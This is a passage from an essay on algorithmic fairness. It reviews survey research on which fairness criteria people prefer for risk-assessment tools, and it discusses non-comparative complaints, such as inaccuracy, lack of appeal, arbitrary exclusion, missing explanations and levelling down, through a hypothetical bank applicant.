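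Srivastava and colleagues calculated the figures for 20 participants per scenario to try to make the task easier. Equal selection rates still matched the responses of 17 participants in the crime scenario, but only nine in the cancer scenario. The paper describes both results as majorities, although nine is less than half of 20.

### Equal mistakes or fewer mistakes

In *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, Bansak and Paulson (2024) studied how much people would give up to make errors equal, which neither study above did. They surveyed about 9,000 Americans. Each respondent saw ten pairs of decision-makers, human or algorithmic, and chose one from each pair to decide on either pretrial release or loans. The survey listed each one's false positive rates for white people and for minorities, and the rate of crimes or defaults resulting from its decisions.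 It also explained that a gap between the two false positive rates raises concerns about discrimination.

These are the average effects in the crime scenario:

| Increase of ten percentage points in | Change in the chance of being chosen |
|---|---|
| Crime rate | −11 points |
| False positive rate for minorities | −8 points |
| False positive rate for white people | −6 points |
| Gap between the false positive rates | −2 points |

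On these estimates, people would on average prefer a judge who jails 20% of harmless white defendants and 30% of harmless minority defendants to one who jails 30% of both groups. The lower rate for white defendants raises the first judge's chance of being chosen by six percentage points, while the gap between the groups lowers it by only two.

When Bansak and Paulson asked directly about priorities, 26% of respondents in the crime scenario put fairness first and 20% chose a low false positive rate. Some may have given the answer they thought they should. Others may not have calculated the gap between the two rates, which the survey did not display. But neither respondents who spent longer on the survey nor those with a college degree gave the gap more weight than other respondents did.

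The stakes also affect which algorithm people prefer. Srivastava and colleagues asked people to choose among three algorithms, one of which was 86% accurate for both sexes. The most accurate one was right for 89% of women and 99% of men, so the equal option was less accurate for both. More people chose the most accurate algorithm when the predictions concerned skin cancer or prison time than when they concerned flu or bail. Mourali, Novakowski and colleagues (2025), in *Public perception of accuracy-fairness trade-offs in algorithmic decisions in the United States*, also found that support for algorithms that reduce gaps between groups fell sharply as the loss of accuracy grew.

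### Newer and non-American samples

Studies from 2025 and 2026 confirm that people disagree, and they give equal error rates no clear lead. Kandul, Hertweck and Leicht-Deobald (2026), in *Utility on the brain*, ran a laboratory experiment in Zurich with 109 participants, all with a background in science or engineering. They considered a fictional American agency that gives job coaching to people it predicts will find work afterwards. Participants saw full tables of correct and incorrect predictions for Black and white job seekers, then chose which figure to compare. About half first received guidance, which asked them who benefits from coaching and whether the comparison should cover everyone or only those whom coaching would help find a job. The published figures imply these choices:

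| Figure to compare across races | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Share of predictions that are correct | 19 | 6 |
| Share of those who would find a job who get coaching | 17 | 31 |
| Share of everyone who gets coaching | 14 | 8 |
| Share of everyone who gets coaching and finds a job | 4 | 10 |

The second row amounts to equal false negative rates. After guidance, 56% of people chose it. Random answers would have led to it about half the time, because half of the possible combinations of answers did. Without guidance, no criterion came close to a majority.

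*Fairness Perceptions in Regression-based Predictive Models* (2025) estimated how much weight people gave to different criteria for a medical tool, using surgeons' decisions as the correct answers. For race, equal errors had a weight of 0.44, equal reliability 0.42 and equal selection 0.14. These participants apparently cared about both of the criteria at issue in the COMPAS dispute, equal errors and equal reliability, and had little interest in equal selection, the criterion that fitted most of Srivastava and colleagues' participants. In *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models* (2025), a study of job matching, people fell into five clusters with different priorities, and two clusters had no particular preference for any fairness measure.

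Support for equal error rates was broader in *Fairness trade-offs in hiring*, where 51 people responded to statements about the principles behind various criteria. They were divided over equal selection rates when base rates differ. But people agree with a principle more readily than they give something up for it. In *I think this is fair* (2025), people who were not AI experts could choose among eight criteria or make up their own, and they selected equal error rates only ten times.

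Such results also depend on which outcome counts as "positive". One participant in *EARN Fairness* (2024) rejected a comparison of false positive rates, saying "I will not consider the fairness among bad people". In that study, a positive result was what qualified people deserve, so a false positive was an unqualified person who got it. ProPublica's false positives were people who had no new arrest, and this participant might well have cared about fairness among them.

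People who are subject to a system may judge its fairness differently from people who only observe it. In *Understanding Decision Subjects' Engagement with and Perceived Fairness of AI Models* (2024), participants received a model's decisions themselves and had chances to improve their qualifications. In one part of the experiment, neither unfairness between groups nor bias against a participant's own group reliably changed how fair the model seemed. Outside experiments, a person refused a loan normally learns only her own result, which isn't enough to work out a group's error rate. *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring and recidivism*, a representative study in Germany, found that people judge errors partly by how they might be affected themselves. For example, unemployment and household income influenced which errors they would accept.

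### Base rates and understanding

Many defenders of COMPAS would expect people to stop objecting to unequal error rates once they learned that the base rates differed. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test so far in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*. Their 85 participants, mostly with some technical training, rated systems for detecting cancer in patients of two unnamed races. Participants preferred a system with equal accuracy for both races when a separate model for each race would be equally accurate, or when they had no information about this. They gave the highest average rating to a system that kept the difference when the separate models differed in accuracy by ten percentage points.

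Tong and colleagues conclude that people can find equality unfair when groups really differ, and they apply this to equal error rates. But participants saw only accuracy figures, not base rates, because the researchers thought base rates would confuse them. Oddly, participants also tended to rate keeping the gap above an equal option that raised accuracy for the worse-served race to the level of the other and harmed nobody, perhaps because they doubted that such a system was possible. The preference for keeping the gap was not statistically significant when the better-served race also had more training data, which suggests that people are less willing to accept a gap they can blame on how someone built the system. A better test would show people the same error rates with and without base rates.

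More information about a model does not guarantee better judgments of its fairness. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026), researchers gave participants different amounts of explanation about an unfair model. Those who received the most were the most likely to call it fair and the least likely to identify what was wrong with it.

### What opinion can settle

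Surveys are good evidence of what people will accept, which matters to anyone who wants to use a predictive system. In 2020, Californians voted against replacing cash bail with algorithmic risk assessments, after a roughly $10 million campaign portrayed the assessments as discriminatory. Harrison and colleagues' results suggest that no fairness criterion would have pleased everyone, and the researchers warn against letting a bare majority in a survey decide.

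A survey can also show how common a philosopher's intuition is. For example, researchers could describe Hedden's coin algorithm to a large sample and ask whether people agree with him that it is fair. Questions about bail are a poor substitute because participants may be reacting to the history of race in American courts rather than to the error rates. If most people thought the coin algorithm was unfair, Hedden would need to explain why they were mistaken, which he might be able to do.

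Srivastava and colleagues go further and argue that the most appropriate criterion is the one that matches people's idea of fairness in the context. *Where Is the Normative Proof?* (2020) objects that this treats people as good judges of what is actually fair, so that their opinions become a kind of "ground truth". The objection is convincing. Similar groups of Mechanical Turk workers favoured different criteria when researchers presented the predictions differently, and a change of display can't change which criterion is correct. A majority may also approve of a system that wrongs a minority. Only 12% of Srivastava and colleagues' participants were Black, and 10% of Harrison and colleagues' were. A more representative sample would measure public opinion better, but it wouldn't stop the majority from being wrong.

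The reasons survey participants give can be more useful than the number who agree with them. For example, one participant objected to wrongly denying bail to 35% of both races, and that objection is reasonable whether or not anyone else shared it.

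## Complaints that do not depend on comparing groups

The survey participant who objected to wrongly denying bail to 35% of both races was not comparing the races. For a similar case, suppose a bank rejects every account applicant its program flags as a likely fraudster. Two groups apply, each with 1,000 honest people and 50 fraudsters.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Honest applicants turned away | 300 of 1,000 | 300 of 1,000 |
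| Fraudsters turned away | 40 of 50 | 40 of 50 |

In both groups, the false positive rate is 30% and the false negative rate is 20%. Since the base rates are the same, the selection rates and predictive values are equal too. Neither group can complain that the bank treats it worse than the other, but Nora, one of the 600 honest people the bank turned away, can still say that she deserved better.

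In a 1974 passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished comparative from non-comparative justice. Justice gives people what they are due, but only in some cases do we need to look at how others fare to tell what that is. If a father leaves one daughter less than her sisters, her complaint is comparative, and it would disappear if he had left them all the same small sum. An innocent prisoner's complaint is non-comparative, and it would remain even if the court started jailing more innocent people, just as Nora's would remain if the bank turned away more honest applicants.

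Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, asks readers to imagine that ProPublica had found no racial gap in COMPAS's errors. We could still ask whether it is just to lock people up for crimes they have not committed yet. That question concerns what the state owes any defendant, and Narayanan thinks the focus on discrimination has drawn attention away from it.

### A system that makes too many mistakes

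Nora might complain that the bank's program is not accurate enough, but she needs a baseline to judge it against. Michelson (2023), in *Developing a Philosophical Framework for Fair Machine Learning*, makes a similar point about pricing software. If sellers' programs learned to keep prices high without any agreement among the sellers, every customer would pay too much. Comparing groups of customers might not reveal this harm, which is the difference between the price they pay and the price in a competitive market.

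We can compare the bank's program with the best one it could have used. If another program costs the same, catches as many fraudsters and wrongly flags only 10% of honest applicants, the bank is needlessly turning away 400 honest people. We can also compare the bank's program with having no program. Thomsen, in *Algorithmic Indirect Discrimination, Fairness and Harm*, counts a system as harmful if we could do better without it. Even the best available method may not be good enough for some purposes. A false positive rate of 30% might be tolerable if a flag led to a phone call, but not if it led to jail.

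The rate also depends on how the bank weighs the two kinds of mistake, since it could wrongly refuse fewer people by accepting more fraudsters. Hellman's court discriminated by demanding less proof against Black defendants. A court that convicted every defendant who was more likely than not to be guilty would treat the races alike, but innocent defendants of every race could complain that it gave too little weight to their freedom.

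Comparing groups can distract from the complaint that a tool doesn't predict what it is sold to predict. A tool that scored applicants at random would have equal error rates across groups, but it would be useless for hiring. Narayanan reports that sellers of automated hiring tools advertise their bias audits, but he knows of no seller that has let outsiders check whether its tool predicts job performance. One tool for assessing video interviews gave the same video a much higher score after someone digitally added a bookshelf or a pair of glasses.

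This complaint is convincing when the bank could have done better at a reasonable cost. If it could not have, and screening is important enough to justify the mistakes, Nora has to complain about her own case instead.

### An accurate system that is wrong about one person

Suppose the bank switches to a program that wrongly flags one honest applicant in a thousand, and nobody can build a better one. If Nora is wrongly flagged, she has received less than she was due, but it doesn't follow that the bank treated her unfairly. Similarly, a jury may convict an innocent woman after a careful trial because the evidence against her is strong but misleading. Her punishment is undeserved, although the jurors did nothing wrong.

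If this alone made the bank unfair, every imperfect system would be unfair. Nora's complaint supports the more limited claim that the bank should give her a way to challenge the decision and should correct it if she is right.

Narayanan thinks the lack of such protections explains many of the harms that people attribute to biased algorithms. One of his examples is the Dutch benefits scandal, which led the prime minister and his cabinet to resign. Automated systems for detecting welfare fraud have often relied on flawed data and given people no chance to appeal. Making false accusations equally common across nationalities would not have given anyone a chance to appeal.

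### Arbitrary mistakes and exclusion

Some mistakes seem worse because there is no good reason behind them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical lender whose records happen to include several borrowers named Jamila, all of whom defaulted. A program trained on these records may learn to give lower scores to anyone named Jamila, although the name has nothing to do with repaying loans. Unlike Friedman and Nissenbaum's random glitch, which would probably affect someone else next time, this mistake would affect a woman named Jamila every time she applied.

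In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2021) consider that people who call such a decision arbitrary might mean that it is unpredictable, that no rule constrains it, or that there is no good reason for it. The program's treatment of Jamila is arbitrary only in the last sense, since the program follows its rule exactly. Creel and Hellman argue that arbitrariness is a moral problem only in special circumstances, so a single arbitrary refusal need not wrong her.

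The situation changes when many organisations use the same program, or different programs trained on the same data. Suppose 1,000 honest people, including Nora, each apply to five banks, and each bank wrongly refuses 30% of them.

| | Banks make independent mistakes | Banks use the same program |
|---|---|---|
| Honest people refused by each bank | 300 | 300 |
| Wrongful refusals in total | 1,500 | 1,500 |
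| Honest people refused by all five banks | about 2 | 300 |

The error rates are the same in both columns, and they could be the same for every race and sex. But in the second column, 300 honest people cannot open an account anywhere. Creel and Hellman argue that the wrong is their exclusion from a whole field of opportunity. An auditor who examined one bank at a time would not find this exclusion.

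The example exaggerates the contrast, because human staff at different banks also share prejudices and rules of thumb, so their mistakes are not independent. Exclusion alone also probably does not explain the wrong. A fraudster whom all five banks correctly refuse is excluded just as completely, yet seems to have a much weaker complaint. So the lack of a good reason must matter too, even if it would matter little in a single refusal.

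This case complicates the argument for the error-rate view. The fourth line of that argument is that bias lies in how errors are distributed. The distribution matters in this case because of how many mistakes fall on the same person, and a group's error rate does not measure that.

### Judgment by statistics about other people

Nora learns that the program flagged her because she had moved house three times in a year, as many fraudsters do. She had moved to look after her mother. She objects that the bank judged her by what other people had done.

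Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, distinguishes individual fairness from individual justice. In machine learning, "individual fairness" means treating similar people similarly, so it still depends on comparing people. Legal philosophers use "individual justice" to mean judging a person on the facts of her own case. Binns argues that the two ideas conflict. A bank that treats everyone with three recent addresses alike satisfies individual fairness, at least if addresses are the right measure of similarity, but Nora is asking for individual justice.

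Nora cannot reasonably object to every generalisation, because a clerk who believed her story would also rely on experience of other people, including how often applicants with such stories turn out to be honest. She could more plausibly object that the bank ignored information it could easily have obtained. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several positions of this kind. Some philosophers want decision-makers to use more detailed statistics. Benjamin Eidelson would allow generalisations even about race or sex, provided the decision-maker also pays attention to how a person's own choices set her apart.

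The objection is stronger when the decision is a punishment. If 95 of the 100 people in a stand at a football match had climbed the fence to get in, few people would fine a spectator just for sitting there, even though the spectator probably climbed it too. A bank that declines to open an account is protecting itself, not punishing the applicant, so it may have more freedom to rely on statistics.

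In *The Moral Affordances of Construing People as Cases*, the sociologist Barbara Kiviat (2023) explains why databases are poorly suited to complaints like Nora's. If we treat people as cases, each with a value for the same list of attributes, we can compare them and settle questions of comparative justice. But to decide what someone is due regardless of others, we often need to know her story. The bank's record, for example, has a field for the number of addresses Nora has had but none for why she moved.

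Kiviat has also studied landlords, with Greene and Yoon. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, landlords who considered applicants individually were more likely than those using screening algorithms to forgive, under certain conditions, even a criminal history that looked serious. This fits Kiviat's theory, although landlords who chose algorithms may have been less forgiving to begin with.

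Listening to people's stories can also create comparative unfairness, because a landlord may sympathise more easily with some applicants than with others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a study by Albright of judges who could override bail recommendations based on risk scores. The judges were more likely to impose cash bail against the recommendation when the defendant was Black. Discretion may therefore give some people a better hearing while making the treatment of groups less equal.

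### Decisions without a human or an explanation

Nora may also object that no person decided her case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument by Eggert that machines have no moral duties and cannot appreciate the moral side of what they do. Citron emphasises the opportunity to challenge a decision and be heard, which automation can remove.

We can test the objection by imagining a clerk who works out the same score by hand and has no authority to depart from it. A person would then handle Nora's application, but she would be no better off. She needs someone who can listen to her reasons and change the result, rather than a clerk who approves whatever the screen shows. An automatic decision with a proper appeal could give her that.

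Being assessed by a machine may still be demeaning in itself. Narayanan argues that this is the main harm of some hiring tools, which make applicants perform for a camera or pop virtual balloons. Employers use such tools mostly for jobs like retail and call-centre work, and rarely to hire the engineers and psychologists who build them. Low-paid workers therefore have a comparative complaint as well, but an audit of a single tool would miss it because the engineers never take the test.

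The last complaint is that nobody can tell Nora why the program flagged her. An explanation would help her find mistakes. If the record of three addresses had combined her details with another customer's, she could correct it only if she knew that the addresses had led to the flag. On this view, explanations matter because they improve accuracy, and nobody would owe her an explanation if the system never made mistakes.

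Others think people are owed explanations even when the result is correct. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2020), in *Algorithms, Agency, and Respect for Persons*, argue that we cannot understand why algorithms matter morally without considering people's autonomy and agency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Vredenburgh's related idea of "informed self-advocacy". This requires people to know in advance how an organisation will make a decision, so they can plan, and afterwards how it reached the result, so they can contest it. Nora would then want to know what counted against her and what she could do differently next time.

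Human decisions are often hard to explain too. A clerk may say that he refused Nora because of her addresses when he really disliked her manner. Philosophers disagree about whether we should demand better explanations from AI systems than from people. But a bank that cannot explain a refusal can still tell Nora what information it used and let her correct it. That would resolve much of the practical complaint.

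### Making one group worse off to reach equality

Non-comparative complaints also explain what is troubling about some ways of equalising error rates. Suppose a system wrongly flags 10% of the innocent people in one group and 20% in another, with 1,000 innocent people in each. Its designers can't lower the second rate, so they raise the first to 20%. The error rates are now equal, but the system wrongly flags 100 more people and nobody is better off. The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the best-known version of the objection to this kind of change, called levelling down, in a debate about equality in general. The method of Hardt and colleagues can have a similar effect, as when the bank in the earlier example refused 122 safe applicants at random.

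Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that many current fairness methods equalise results by making every group worse off or by bringing the better-served groups down to the level of the worst. They use the example of cancer screening. If a hospital equalises its results by missing more cancers in the better-served group, more patients go without treatment and it finds no extra cancers in the other group.

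They propose requiring a minimum level of performance for every group instead. In the example above, a regulator might set a maximum false positive rate of 15%.

| | Innocent people wrongly flagged in each group | Equal false positive rates? | Within the 15% limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 100 and 200 | No | No |
| After levelling down | 200 and 200 | Yes | No |
| After improving the second group's results | 100 and 150 | No | Yes |

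The limit is a non-comparative standard, although an auditor would check it group by group. It gives designers no reason to make anyone's results worse. But someone still has to set the limit, and if designers can meet it only by missing more guilty people, the regulator has to decide whether to accept that. The 150 people in the second group also keep whatever individual complaints they had before.

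Thomsen uses a similar case to argue for a stronger conclusion, that unequal accuracy cannot be what makes a system morally bad. A hospital's program classifies tumours correctly for 99% of patients in the majority and 95% in a minority, and nobody can raise the minority's figure. With 1,000 patients in each group, the only way to equalise accuracy is to misdiagnose 40 more patients in the majority. Thomsen argues that this would not be an improvement in any respect.

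Some egalitarians reply that levelling down can be better in one respect, because it increases equality, but worse overall. On this view, the hospital should not misdiagnose anyone on purpose, but the inequality remains a reason for regret. Thomsen answers that these egalitarians care about how well people's whole lives go, and error rates are a poor guide to that. If the group with the 10% error rate is poor and the group with the 20% rate is rich, raising the poor group's rate to 20% would equalise the errors but widen the inequality between the two groups' lives.

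Another defence appeals to the philosopher John Broome's view that fairness requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. Holm (2023), in *The Fairness in Algorithmic Fairness*, interprets a prominent class of group comparisons, including comparisons of error rates, as applications of this principle. If innocent people in both groups have equally strong claims not to be flagged, equal error rates may be fairer even when they are worse for everyone, because fairness is only one of the things that matter.

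Castro and Loi, in *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness*, object that Broome's principle is about the chances of individuals, not the averages of groups. Half of Nora's group might have faced a 10% risk of a wrongful flag and the other half a 50% risk, and the group's rate would still be 30%, the same as if everyone had faced a 30% risk. Equal group rates can therefore hide comparative complaints between individuals.

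The objection to levelling down doesn't apply when people compete for a fixed number of places. If a university with 100 places overrates applicants from one group, correcting this makes some of them worse off but redistributes their places to other applicants. In other cases, a temporary loss might be justified if it gave designers a reason to improve the system for everyone. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that levelling down could sometimes be justified, but find that researchers do not do the measurement and analysis needed to justify it.

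The objection succeeds against equalising error rates whatever the consequences, but it is weaker against treating unequal rates as a sign of bias. Someone can regard the gap between 10% and 20% as evidence that the designers neglected the second group, and tell them to reduce the 20% rate, without seeing any point in raising the 10% rate. Thomsen's hospital case rules out neglect by stipulating that no improvement is possible.

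### Fairness, justice and due process

Some people would say that Nora's complaints are not about fairness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they use "fairness" only for comparisons and "justice" for what a person is due regardless of how others are treated. US constitutional law has a similar division. The equal protection clause mainly covers complaints that the government treats some people worse than others, while the due process clause covers complaints that it has not treated a person as it should.

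Philosophers disagree about how to use the words "justice" and "fairness". In *Justice as Fairness*, Rawls (1958) denied that the two concepts are the same but considered fairness the fundamental idea in justice. His view does not fit a neat division between comparative and non-comparative complaints.

The division is useful in practice because different complaints need different evidence. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin case about COMPAS, the defendant argued that the use of his score violated due process because the company kept its formula secret, so he could not check the score's accuracy, and because a score derived from data about groups denied him an individualised sentence. Comparing error rates by race would not have resolved either argument. The court allowed judges to use the scores, but not as the deciding factor, and required written warnings about their limits.

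Separate names can also mislead customers. If "fairness" covers only comparisons between groups, a company that passes a fairness audit may give the impression that nothing else could be wrong. It can avoid this by publishing what the audit measured.

Nora's complaints show that a system with equal error rates can still treat people unacceptably. They do not refute the claim that error alone is not bias, because she can say that the program is inaccurate, that the bank should have listened to her, or that it should have explained its decision, without suggesting that either favours anyone. A program that is too suspicious of everyone would count as biased only under a broader definition, such as Kelly's systematic departure from a standard.

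The two standards can also favour different systems. Suppose the bank finds a new program that catches as many fraudsters as the old one but wrongly flags 5% of honest applicants in one group and 8% in the other. It would turn away 130 honest people instead of 600, and both groups would be much better off. Yet the new program would fail the test of equal error rates, which the old one passes.
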